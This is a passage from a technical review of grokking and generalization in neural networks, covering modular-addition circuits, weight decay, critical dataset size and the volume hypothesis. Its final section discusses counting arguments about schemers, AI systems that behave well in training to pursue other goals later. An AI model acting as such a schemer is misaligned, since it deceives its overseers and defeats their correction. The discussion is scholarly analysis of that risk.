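Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in behaviour. Restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only the five frequencies, and shows how well the rule works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are removed, and shows how well the network does without the rule.

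These measures divide training into three phases (an epoch is one pass through the training data):

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During memorization, the network fits the training pairs without using the five frequencies. During circuit formation, its training loss stays flat while it depends more and more on these frequencies, which means it is replacing stored answers with the rule. During cleanup, weight decay removes the remaining stored answers. This depends on the relative size of the weights needed to store answers and to compute them.

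Test accuracy therefore jumps after the network has built most of the rule. Until cleanup, what remains of memorization interferes with the rule's answers on new pairs. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the five frequencies from partly trained networks, accuracy improved.

The progress measures have a practical weakness because, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen.

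Chopra found evidence against a simple version of the idea that networks find the rule because training forces them into a more compact form. Chopra measured compactness by effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a network's weights use. Effective rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%. Forcing part of the network to have a low rank delayed grokking, and doing the same to the input layer prevented it in 15 of 20 runs. By this measure, compactness is a result of finding the rule.

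### Why training finds waves

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies why gradient descent builds waves, which taking apart a finished network doesn't explain. It uses a simpler network with no attention and a single layer of 512 hidden neurons, trained on addition modulo 23.

A neuron's random starting weights are a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. For each frequency, let α be its strength in the neuron's input weights, β its strength in the output weights, and D the angle by which the input and output waves are out of alignment. While the weights are small, the strengths grow at approximately these rates, where p is the modulus:

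rate of change of α = 2pαβ cos D

rate of change of β = pα² cos D

Meanwhile, D shrinks towards zero. Suppose two frequencies start equally strong, one misaligned by 10 degrees and the other by 60. The cosines of these angles are 0.98 and 0.5, so the better-aligned frequency grows about twice as fast. Growth speeds up as the strengths increase, so the stronger frequency's lead widens until it dominates the neuron. He and colleagues call this a lottery because the random starting weights decide which frequency dominates. They derived the equations for neurons that square their input and for training on the complete table. Experiments with a more common type of neuron showed nearly the same pattern.

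They also explain how the neurons combine. Each neuron's scores contain errors that depend on its frequency and phase, but most of these errors cancel if the neurons cover all frequencies evenly and their phases are evenly spread. For 5 + 4 modulo 23, the proof implies a score of 10.5 for the right answer, 9. The answers 10 and 8, which are twice 5 and twice 4, score 4.75, and all others score −1. These scores are up to a common scale.

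When He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the pairs with weight decay, the memorizing phase did not produce a pure lookup table. By the end of that phase, the network already got about 70% of the test pairs right. All of these were mirror images of training pairs, such as 4 + 5 when the training data included 5 + 4. The network adds its two input signals together, so it can't distinguish the two orders. Its neurons also already had dominant frequencies, mixed with weaker ones that weight decay later removed, so the network had stored a distorted version of the rule that worked only for training pairs and their mirror images.

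The phases differ between networks. In this one, the weights kept growing as test accuracy began to improve, and started to shrink only around step 10,000. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, the weights shrank throughout circuit formation.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that the earlier analysis describes the weights as waves from the start, and they derive the waves from the training data. For a fixed first number x, the data pair each second number y with the answer y + x, which is a shift by x places. Shifting a wave changes only its phase, and waves are the basic patterns that all shifts preserve in this way. The equations for training therefore separate into an independent set for each frequency. Weight decay eliminates neurons in which no frequency grows fast enough. Wang and colleagues used the same method to predict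 the frequency that networks would learn for another operation, XOR, and confirmed the prediction by experiment.

Another experiment used training data in which 10% of the answers were random. With a small amount of weight decay, the network reproduced almost all of the training answers, both correct and random, and got almost all of the test pairs right. It had learned the rule for addition and stored the random answers as exceptions.

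### Two ways to add

Networks trained on the same pairs can learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention used the rotation method, which they call the Clock. When they held the attention step constant, the networks learned a different method, the Pizza.

A Pizza network finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and calculates the answer from the line through the midpoint and the centre. This works badly when the numbers are almost opposite each other, because the midpoint is then close to the centre. The method multiplies every score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. In the example modulo 7, this lowers the right answer's score from 1 to 0.90 for 5 + 4, and to 0.22 for 5 + 1. The network uses several circles to compensate, since numbers that are almost opposite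 on one circle usually aren't on another. One Pizza network was 32.8% accurate with a single circle and 91.4% accurate with three.

McCracken and colleagues argue that both methods carry out the same abstract algorithm. In their account, each neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together on its circle, and combining the groups leaves a single answer. This resembles working out a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

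The Clock and the Pizza can count as one algorithm or two, depending on how much detail the description includes. Levesque's assumption that all short methods of addition resemble one another is true at the abstract level but not for the individual steps. Even if a network answered all pairs correctly, including those held back from training, we could not tell from its accuracy which steps it uses.

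### Training accuracy and the table objection

The table objection assumes that two systems can perform equally well using different internal mechanisms. In grokking, a single network does this at different points in training. The transformer for addition modulo 113 fits its training pairs after both 1,400 and 14,000 epochs, but it relies on stored answers at the earlier point and on a rule at the later one. Training accuracy alone would not reveal the change.

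Test accuracy reveals the change late, because the network spent thousands of epochs building a working rule while still failing on new pairs. Similarly, the taxi network had a faithful map of Manhattan but often failed when forced off its route. Poor performance on new inputs is therefore weak evidence that a network has no internal rule or model.

A delayed jump in test accuracy alone also doesn't show that a system has found an algorithm. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced such jumps on images, language and molecules, and eliminated them on the kind of arithmetic task where grokking was first seen. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking even in linear regression, which only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The evidence for an algorithm in modular addition comes from examining the networks' internal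 computations.

That evidence comes from a task with 12,769 possible inputs and a rule without exceptions. Most environments are larger and less regular, and a network trained on one might keep a mix of rules and stored cases, as Wang and colleagues' network did with random answers.

The learned rule is also an algorithm for arithmetic, not a model that an agent uses to act. If the first number is a position on a ring and the second is a move, the network predicts where the move leads. But it has no goals and never chooses a move, so it meets only half of the structural claim. An agent that has to choose the move from its current position to a given goal can subtract the position from the goal, modulo 113. It could reach every goal on the ring this way without predicting where any move leads. Power and colleagues found that transformers can learn modular subtraction too.

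## When weight decay, data and model size remove the memorized solution

The transformer that learned addition modulo 113 replaced its stored answers with a rule, although it had room for the complete table and already fitted every training pair. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the change to the size of the weights each solution needs.

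### What stored answers cost

The network gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Once it gets every training pair right, scaling up its weights widens the gap between the right answer's score and the others, which makes the right answer more probable and lowers the loss. Weight decay counters this growth with a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The weights stop growing when further growth would add as much to the penalty as it would subtract from the loss.

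Varma and colleagues apply this reasoning to circuits, the parts of a network that carry out an identifiable computation from input to output. One circuit may store the training answers while another computes them from a rule. They call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. If the rule is more efficient than the stored answers, gradient descent can lower the combined loss and penalty by strengthening the rule and weakening the stored answers, even after training accuracy is perfect. Grokking also requires the network to learn the rule more slowly than it memorizes, since otherwise generalization would not be delayed.

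They checked these conditions in a simulation where gradient descent could adjust the strengths of two fixed sets of answers. One set was right on every input, while the other was right on the training inputs and confidently wrong on the rest. When the first set was more efficient but slower to grow, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the first set was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both sets grew equally fast, test loss fell without a delay. Both sets were lookup tables, so the simulation tests only the competition between circuits, not how a network computes a rule.

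### The critical dataset size

A memorizing circuit must store one more answer for each new training pair, while a circuit that computes the correct rule doesn't have to change. Varma and colleagues inferred that the two circuits are equally efficient at some critical dataset size. They give no formula for this size, but an example with invented numbers can show how it arises.

Suppose scores grow in proportion to the weights. Giving the right answer a score of 1 then takes 2 units of squared weight per training pair with stored answers, while the rule takes 2,400 units however many pairs there are. For D pairs, the totals are 2D and 2,400, which are equal at D = 1,200. Weight decay multiplies both totals by the same factor, so its strength doesn't affect this critical dataset size.

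A network can also use both circuits. If the rule supplies a share r of each score and the stored answers supply the rest, the cost is

2,400 r² + 2D (1 − r)²

This is lowest when r = 2D / (2D + 2,400).

| Training pairs | Cost of stored answers alone | Cost of rule alone | Rule's share in the cheapest mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 2,400 | 29% |
| 1,200 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 50% |
| 3,830 | 7,660 | 2,400 | 76% |

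If the memorizing circuit gives a confident wrong answer to each unseen pair, the network gets these pairs right only when the rule's share is above half. So test accuracy jumps at the critical size, although the mixture changes gradually. Varma and colleagues proved that the best solution in their simulation can also be a single circuit instead of a mixture, depending on how fast scores grow with the weights.

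### Losing a rule

Varma and colleagues measured separately how large a network's weights must be to memorize answers and to apply the rule. They trained some transformers on random answers, which a network can only memorize, and others on enough correct pairs that the rule produced nearly all of the output. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach a given score, while the others did not. The weight size needed varied considerably with the random initialization, and some memorizing networks needed smaller weights for the same score than some that used the rule.

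The account also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has learned, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113 and then continued training on a small subset. The rule still gave the right answer for every pair in the subset. Yet when the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. As predicted, the subset size at which accuracy fell hardly depended on the strength of weight decay. They found similar losses on many other arithmetic tasks.

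Near the critical size, they looked for semi-grokking, in which a network improves late but only partly. At least 6 of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs clearly ended this way, one of them with 83% test accuracy. Other runs were only temporarily stuck. One with 1,532 pairs stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs and then reached 100%.

The critical dataset size also depends on a network's earlier training. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached 70% test accuracy, while networks that had already learned the rule kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification. Two networks with the same design, data and weight decay may therefore rely on stored answers to different degrees.

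### Moving among solutions that fit

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, illustrates the effect of weight decay with a model that has only two weights. The model estimates x₁ + x₂ as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example. Training starts with weights of −1 and 1 and reaches about 0 and 2 within ten steps. The model then just doubles the second number, so its answer to 3 + 4 is 8.

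Weight decay then moves the weights along the line of perfect fits. The sum of their squares falls from 0² + 2² = 4 towards 1² + 1² = 2, and after a few hundred steps both weights are close to 1. The model can now add any two numbers, although it was trained on only one example.

Musat proved that, if the weight decay and the training steps are small enough, a large network that fits its data stays close to the set of perfect fits and moves along it in the direction that shrinks the weights fastest. When Musat trained small networks on modular addition, their updates matched the predicted direction best as the networks began to generalize.

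Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that the slow phase begins after a time of about 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, so halving λ doubles the wait. They point out that their theorem is only about optimization and doesn't imply that test performance improves. Musat's training example, for instance, also fits the rule 3x₁ − x₂. If that were the true rule, weight decay would still move the weights towards 1 and 1, and the model would be wrong on nearly every other input.

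Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, studied networks whose starting weights are larger than usual by a factor α. They proved that these networks stay near their first solution for a long time and leave it abruptly at a time of about

(ln α) / λ

Here time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. During the first phase, the weights shrink in proportion to e^(−λt), so they take a time of (ln α)/λ to lose the extra factor of α. With λ = 0.001, the transition comes at about 4,600 for α = 100 and about 9,200 for α = 10,000.

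In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, the first solution is provably a lookup table. The task is to fill in a symmetric grid of numbers from a few known entries. At first the model reproduces the known entries and their mirror images and puts zero everywhere else. They tested this on a 97-by-97 multiplication table with 5% of the entries known. The model fitted those entries in about ten steps, but its error on the others dropped only after about a million steps.

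They also constructed a task where the solution the model learns first is right and the one with smaller weights is wrong. A model trained on it reached 100% test accuracy and later fell to nearly 50%, no better than guessing, which they call "misgrokking". A preference for small weights improves generalization only if the true rule is among the solutions with small weights.

### Grokking without weight decay

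Varma and colleagues say that the biggest limitation of their explanation is its reliance on weight decay, since some networks grok without it, though more slowly. They suspect that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits and that weight decay adds to this effect. Lyu and colleagues also found that networks learning modular addition without weight decay eventually generalized perfectly, but they improved gradually rather than sharply.

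*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) offers a different explanation. In an early "lazy" phase, a network may fit its data by combining the features its random starting weights provide, without changing those features much. In the later "rich" phase, it develops features suited to the task. If the starting features suit the task badly, the network fits its training data long before it can generalize. Large starting weights prolong the lazy phase, which would explain why earlier experiments linked the delay to the size of the weights.

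The paper demonstrated this in polynomial regression and, as Leon (2026) notes in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, used ordinary gradient descent with no weight decay. This appears to contradict Boursier and colleagues, who write that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking can't occur in regression tasks without weight decay. Leon adds that the delay occurs only when there is enough data for the network to learn good features, but not so much that its first solution already generalizes.

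Sometimes a network without weight decay fails to generalize because of rounding errors. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that after fitting the training data, such networks mostly keep scaling up their scores. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, once the right answer's score leads the others by about 20, its probability rounds to exactly 1. The loss for that example is then exactly zero, and the example no longer changes the weights. When the researchers replaced the function that converts scores to probabilities with one that avoids this problem, their networks grokked without any regularization. They also designed a training method that stops the network from merely scaling up its scores, and networks trained this way generalized quickly.

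### A race between memorizing and generalizing

The efficiency account concerns which solution is more efficient in the long run. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* relates a network's size to a separate question, which solution the network finds first. The experiments used small transformers trained on half of the pairs for division modulo a prime p. Memorization time is the number of epochs a model takes to fit random answers containing as much information as the training set. Generalization time is the number of epochs it takes to get 99% of the held-out pairs right.

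For division modulo 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits. At the measured capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, a model with 55,000 parameters could store them all. Many models larger than this learned the training pairs and the held-out pairs together, so spare capacity alone did not make a model memorize first. Only considerably larger models memorized first and generalized later. The smallest models learned neither the training pairs nor the held-out pairs.

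The paper fits a formula to each time. P is the number of parameters, and f is the fraction of the model's capacity that the training answers would fill:

memorization time ≈ 2.94 e^(15.5 f)

generalization time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ p^(−0.452) P^(−1.11)

For division modulo 113, the formulas give these times:

| Parameters | Capacity the answers would fill | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|
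| 150,000 | 37% | 880 | 170 |
| 400,000 | 14% | 25 | 57 |
| 10 million | 0.6% | 3.2 | 1.6 |

A model with 150,000 parameters has nearly three times the capacity it needs to memorize the data, but memorizing would take it about five times as long as finding the rule. With 400,000 parameters, memorizing is faster. With 10 million, both are very fast, and finding the rule is faster again. The range of sizes at which memorization comes first narrows as p increases, and the formulas predict that it disappears at p ≈ 168. For larger primes, no model of any size should consistently grok.

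The researchers fitted the formulas to the ten primes from 97 to 139 and tested the prediction on larger ones. No model size grokked in all ten runs for 193, 197 or 199. But grokking was consistent in five cases for 173, 181 and 191, so the predicted limit is only approximate (its 95% interval runs from 149 to 193). For the fitted primes, the size at which the two times were equal was a good guide to where grokking began, though grokking began at sizes about 32% smaller. The formulas need new constants for each training setup, and experiments with different depths and starting weights were inconclusive.

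Morris and colleagues claimed that language models begin to generalize when the data exceed their capacity. The division experiments partly support this, because the smallest models that succeeded were slightly too small to store the training answers. But larger models often generalized immediately despite having much more capacity than they needed to store those answers, so models don't have to run out of capacity to generalize. The results may differ because a single rule gives every answer in division, while no single rule predicts all of a text.

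### How much data and weight decay are enough

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, compared the effects of data, weight decay, learning rate and width (the number of neurons in a layer). The study covered 384 configurations of a simple network on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalized within 150,000 steps. For these runs, the number of steps needed was roughly proportional to

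H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64)

where H is the width, D the fraction of pairs in the training data, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the data makes generalization about 4.1 times as fast. Doubling the weight decay makes it 1.6 times as fast, and doubling the width only 1.2 times. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation between runs.

Kataria also tracked the weights in 14 runs with a delay between memorization and generalization. In all of them, the weights shrank during the delay, typically to about 42% of their earlier size. This fits the theory that networks move towards solutions with smaller weights. However, that theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/λ, a stronger dependence on weight decay than Kataria found. Its proofs assume plain gradient descent and almost no weight decay, whereas Kataria used a more complex optimizer and much more weight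 decay.

Almost every run generalized at a weight decay of 1 or more, and nearly 60% did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that below 1 the memorized solution is stable and generalization is suppressed, but the results at 0.1 don't support such a strict boundary. By Kataria's formula, generalization takes more than four times as many steps at 0.1 as at 1, so some of the runs that didn't generalize at 0.1 may just have needed more time.

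In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) places the boundary much lower, at about 0.016, for transformers learning addition modulo 97. Below it, networks almost never generalized during training. Between 0.1 and 2, nearly all of them did, and the time they took fell from 1,090 epochs to 83. At 10, training failed, and every attention head (one of several units that combine information from the inputs) produced the same pattern. Other network designs had boundaries between 0.014 and 0.051. Verma also continued 20 runs for 20,000 epochs, and 4 of them lost the ability to generalize.

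Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, likewise report that weight decay works only within a narrow range. All five of their four-layer networks failed to generalize in one setting, while all five succeeded in another with a quarter of the weight decay. Manir and Rupa think the stronger weight decay prevented the networks from even fitting the training data. But the successful networks were also twice as wide and trained at three times the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay.

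### When stored answers survive

In these experiments, the network replaces a memorized table of the training answers with a rule if the data follow one it can learn and the number of examples is well above the critical number. Training must also continue for long enough, with moderate weight decay or something else with a similar effect. A small enough network may never form the table, because it learns the rule sooner.

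The lookup table remains if the answers follow no rule, since no solution with smaller weights can replace it. It can also remain when there is a rule but too few examples. Varma and colleagues note that if a task has few possible inputs, even the complete set may be below the critical size. For example, addition modulo 5 has only 25 pairs, and storing 25 answers may take smaller weights than computing them.

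Part of the table can survive if the data contain exceptions to the rule. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on half of the pairs for addition modulo 113 and replaced up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones. At 80%, about 1,280 answers were right and about 5,100 were wrong. The networks did badly on new pairs. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, the same networks got almost all new pairs right. The networks had learned to add, but the removed parts, which mostly reproduced the wrong answers, had interfered with their answers to new pairs.

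Larger networks generalized better even after they had fitted all the wrong answers. With stronger weight decay, a network had to be larger to fit them, as one would expect if fitting each exception adds to the weight penalty. The networks also fitted wrong answers slightly sooner than right ones, and Liu and Lu saw the same order early in training on handwritten digits. Arpit and colleagues had found that networks learn patterns before noise, but Liu and Lu used the whole training set at every step.

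Liu and Lu then tried to separate the neurons that compute the rule from those that store exceptions. The neurons they selected for the rule did better on new pairs than the whole network, but not nearly as well as the network with only its strongest frequencies. Apparently the same neurons both compute the rule and store exceptions. Someone looking for a distinct table or rule in such a network may find neither, even though the network uses both.

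Varma and colleagues expect larger models to contain many circuits that differ widely in efficiency and learning speed. If so, each regularity in the data may have its own critical dataset size, and an agent could compute its responses to common situations while storing those to rare ones. Weight decay, like a cap on description length, doesn't guarantee that the agent computes responses with a world model, since a rule that makes no predictions may need smaller weights than a world model does.

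## How common memorizing networks are among those that fit the data

Zhang and colleagues' small image classifier generalized nearly as well without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the main reason networks avoid memorized solutions. Networks avoid them even though simple counting suggests that memorization should be the normal result. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small random batches of examples.) There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, ways to label the test images, and a large enough network can produce any of them while fitting the training images perfectly. More than half of these labellings get between 47 and 53 test images wrong, as we would expect from a lookup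 table that guessed. Only about one in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong, yet the trained networks got fewer than two wrong on average.

### Functions and the settings that produce them

A network's parameters determine a function, meaning the answers it gives to all inputs, and many parameter settings can determine the same function. Counting functions weights them all equally. Drawing the parameters at random instead weights each function in proportion to the volume of settings that produce it, where volume extends area to any number of dimensions.

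A single artificial neuron is enough to show the difference. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and it answers "yes" when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

Suppose the training data give the answer "yes" for (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and don't include (1, 1). Two functions fit: one always answers "yes", and the other answers "no" only for (1, 1). They are equally likely if we give every function equal weight. But suppose we use a neuron that answers "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b uniformly between −1 and 1 and keep only the draws that fit the data, the neuron answers "yes" to (1, 1) in 13 cases out of 14. It answers "no" only when w₁ and w₂ are both negative and outweigh b together but not separately, which happens in few draws.

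In a lookup table where each of the four rows has its own parameter, and the answer is "yes" when that parameter is positive, fitting three rows has no effect on the fourth. The two functions that fit those three rows therefore take up the same volume of parameter space. So counting functions gives the right odds for a table whose gaps are filled at random, but the wrong odds for a network whose inputs share parameters.

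### Why simple functions take up more volume

In a large network, a simple function leaves many parameters free. Suppose a small network with w units per layer fits the data, and a larger one has D layers of W units. The larger network computes the same function if w units in each layer copy the small network and the remaining units have almost no influence on them. This constrains roughly wWD of about W²D weights, or 1% when w = 10 and W = 1,000. A function that needs more units leaves fewer weights free, so it takes up a smaller share of the volume of parameter space.

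Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, used this redundancy to prove a generalization bound for a network drawn uniformly from all those that fit n examples. If we ignore logarithms and a factor for the small network's depth, the bound on the error rate is proportional to wWD/n. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the smallest network that explains the data, although the larger network's size still matters.

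They also proved a bound for data with some wrong answers. In the proof, they add units to the small network that produce a narrow spike at each wrong example, which in effect adds a lookup table of exceptions to a rule. They don't assume that the randomly drawn network works this way. This bound is much weaker than the first. If a fixed share ε of the answers is wrong, it approaches Wε as the data grow, so at width W = 1,000 it is uninformative unless fewer than about one answer in 1,000 is wrong.

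*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) relates such results to the Occam bound. Suppose one random network in a million computes the right function. Anyone who draws networks until one fits the data will almost certainly stop within a few million draws, so only a few million functions have had a chance to fit by luck. With 1,000 training examples, the union bound then limits the error rate to about 2%, with 95% confidence.

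### Drawing networks until one fits

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew network parameters at random until they fit the training data, a procedure they call guess and check. The networks had more than 10,000 parameters and were fitted to between 2 and 32 images from two categories. Such a network could fit its training images while getting all 10,000 test images wrong. But the randomly drawn networks did about as well on test images as networks trained by SGD with similar training losses. Chiang and colleagues therefore proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the parameter settings that fit the data, those that generalize well take up far more volume than those that don't.

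Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that Chiang and colleagues' comparison had put gradient descent at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues started training from weights between −1 and 1, which produce such large outputs that the loss is tiny as soon as the training answers are right, and learning nearly stops. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, Peleg and Hein got 83.6% test accuracy from networks trained this way and 82.8% from random draws. With standard starting weights, the trained networks reached 96.3%. Random draws did no better with standard weights than before, because rescaling a layer doesn't change this kind of network's answers. When Peleg and Hein further trained random networks that already fitted the data, nearly all of them improved.

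Gradient descent is therefore better than random choice at finding networks that generalize, at least with so little data. But the random networks that fit still do much better than a lookup table would. They are right 82.8% of the time on average, while a table that stored the 16 training images and gave random answers for all others would be right 50% of the time. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce Chiang and colleagues' result with an architecture they call an "unbiased learner", which is evidence that the result depends on how ordinary networks turn parameters into functions.

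Guess and check quickly becomes impractical, since a random function matches 32 yes-or-no labels only once in 4.3 billion tries. Pakman and colleagues used another method to study networks that fit 600 images in ten categories. Their main network had 75,958 weights, each either −1 or 1. A program moved between settings of the weights by flipping a few at a time, and steered away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. They estimated how many settings produced each combination from how strongly the program had to avoid it in order to visit all combinations equally. The table gives the most common test accuracy among settings that fit every training image. Guessing would score 10%.

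| Training images | Digits, random draw | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random draw | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks as the data grow. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues, who used larger datasets and often found that typical solutions generalized as well as SGD's or better. But the conclusion depends on how one measures the advantage. On digits, the random networks made 1.7 times as many mistakes as networks trained on all the images at once when there were 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when there were 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. It also fell on digits, from 1.6 to 1.4, when the random networks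 were compared with networks trained on small batches, which did worse than those trained on all the images at once.

Researchers also disagree about the effects of width and depth. Peleg and Hein found that adding width made no difference to randomly drawn networks and that adding depth hurt them. Pakman and colleagues found that width helped and depth had mixed effects. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved that width hurts and depth helps in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a network that learns a grid of numbers as a product of smaller grids.

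### Whether trained networks resemble random draws

Test accuracy is a crude way to compare two methods, because they can make the same number of mistakes on different images. In the experiment with odd and even digits, Mingard and colleagues compared the labellings themselves. They trained a network with two hidden layers a million times from different starting weights, stopping each run once the network fitted the training images. Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images is not feasible, so they estimated the results of the random draws with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes infinitely wide random networks.

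The average error was 1.61% for the estimated random draws and 1.88% for SGD. The same few tens of labellings, out of 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible, accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. This is strong evidence that the preference for good solutions exists before training begins. Peleg and Hein object that the approximation requires infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks. Also, 100 test images can't reveal rare differences.

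In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used a task small enough to sample random networks directly. The input is seven bits and the answer is one bit. Training on 64 of the 128 possible inputs leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit, and choosing one of these uniformly does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. A random network is much more likely to compute a particular function if that function has a short description. Each extra bit of description length roughly halves a function's probability but doubles the number of functions. The two effects cancel, so a random network is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity.

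They then weakened this preference by drawing the starting weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that the network usually computed one of those. After training, this network did much worse than the original when the correct function was simple, and both did badly when the correct function was very complex.

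Larger starting weights can also keep a network in the "lazy" phase of gradient descent for longer, so the worse results might come partly from training itself. But the researchers could predict how complex the trained networks' functions would be using only the random draws and the data, which would be surprising if training had contributed much.

### The volume around a single network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, separate the contributions of architecture and training with an identity. For two regions of parameter space, A and B, that both fit the data,

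P(A) / P(B) = [V(A) / V(B)] × [F(A) / F(B)]

P is the probability that training ends in a region, V is the probability that a random draw lands there, and F is P divided by V. If good solutions have 1,000 times the volume of bad ones and 10 times the F, training finds a good solution 10,000 times as often as a bad one. The volume hypothesis holds that the difference in volume matters more than the difference in F.

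One way to estimate these volumes is to start from a trained network, move its parameters in random directions, and measure how far they can go before the network's outputs change noticeably. For a language model with 31 million parameters, this method gives an estimated chance of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 that randomly drawn parameters land in that region around the trained network. That is about 39 bits per parameter, roughly ten times the memorization capacity that Morris and colleagues measured, so the figure can't be read as an amount of stored data.

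They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by rewarding it for wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalized worse. For much of training, the region around the poisoned network was larger than the region around the normal one. It became smaller only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit, and was still smaller at the end of training.

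This result agrees with the volume hypothesis but is only indirect evidence for it. If there were enough bad solutions, they could take up more volume in total even if each one occupied a smaller region. The method also nearly always underestimates volume, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true values.

### The dispute over counting arguments

The difference between counting functions and measuring volume matters in a debate about AI risk. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the usual form of a counting argument: there are many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. One such argument concerns schemers, AI systems that behave well in training so they can pursue other goals later. According to this argument, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers because a schemer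 could have almost any goal.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue partly that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks will memorize, because most functions that fit the training data fail on all other data. Networks usually generalize, so the reasoning must be unreliable.

One critic replied that this is hindsight, because people were right to expect overfitting until researchers found techniques to prevent it. The experiments only partly support this reply. Random draws, which use no training technique, still produce networks that do far better than a lookup table. But people chose the architectures and the range of the weights, and Mingard and colleagues' network generalized much worse when the range was poorly chosen.

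The example of memorization shows that counting functions gives the wrong answer for networks, but counting parameter settings could still work. That count favours generalization when a small network can fit the data. With random labels, no solution generalizes, however much of parameter space it occupies. Pakman and colleagues argue that whether a solution generalizes depends on the test as well as the training data, so they consider the preference for simple functions a better basic explanation than the volume of parameter space.

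### From simple functions to agents

The direct measurements used at most 600 training images and networks with about 150,000 weights or fewer, and none of the experiments involved an agent choosing actions. Training also may not find a typical solution. In grokking, a network memorizes the training data before it generalizes, so either memorizing solutions are common for that task or training first found an uncommon one. Scherlis and Belrose doubt that ordinary training samples solutions strictly in proportion to their volume, and note that a method that would do so in principle takes unrealistically long.

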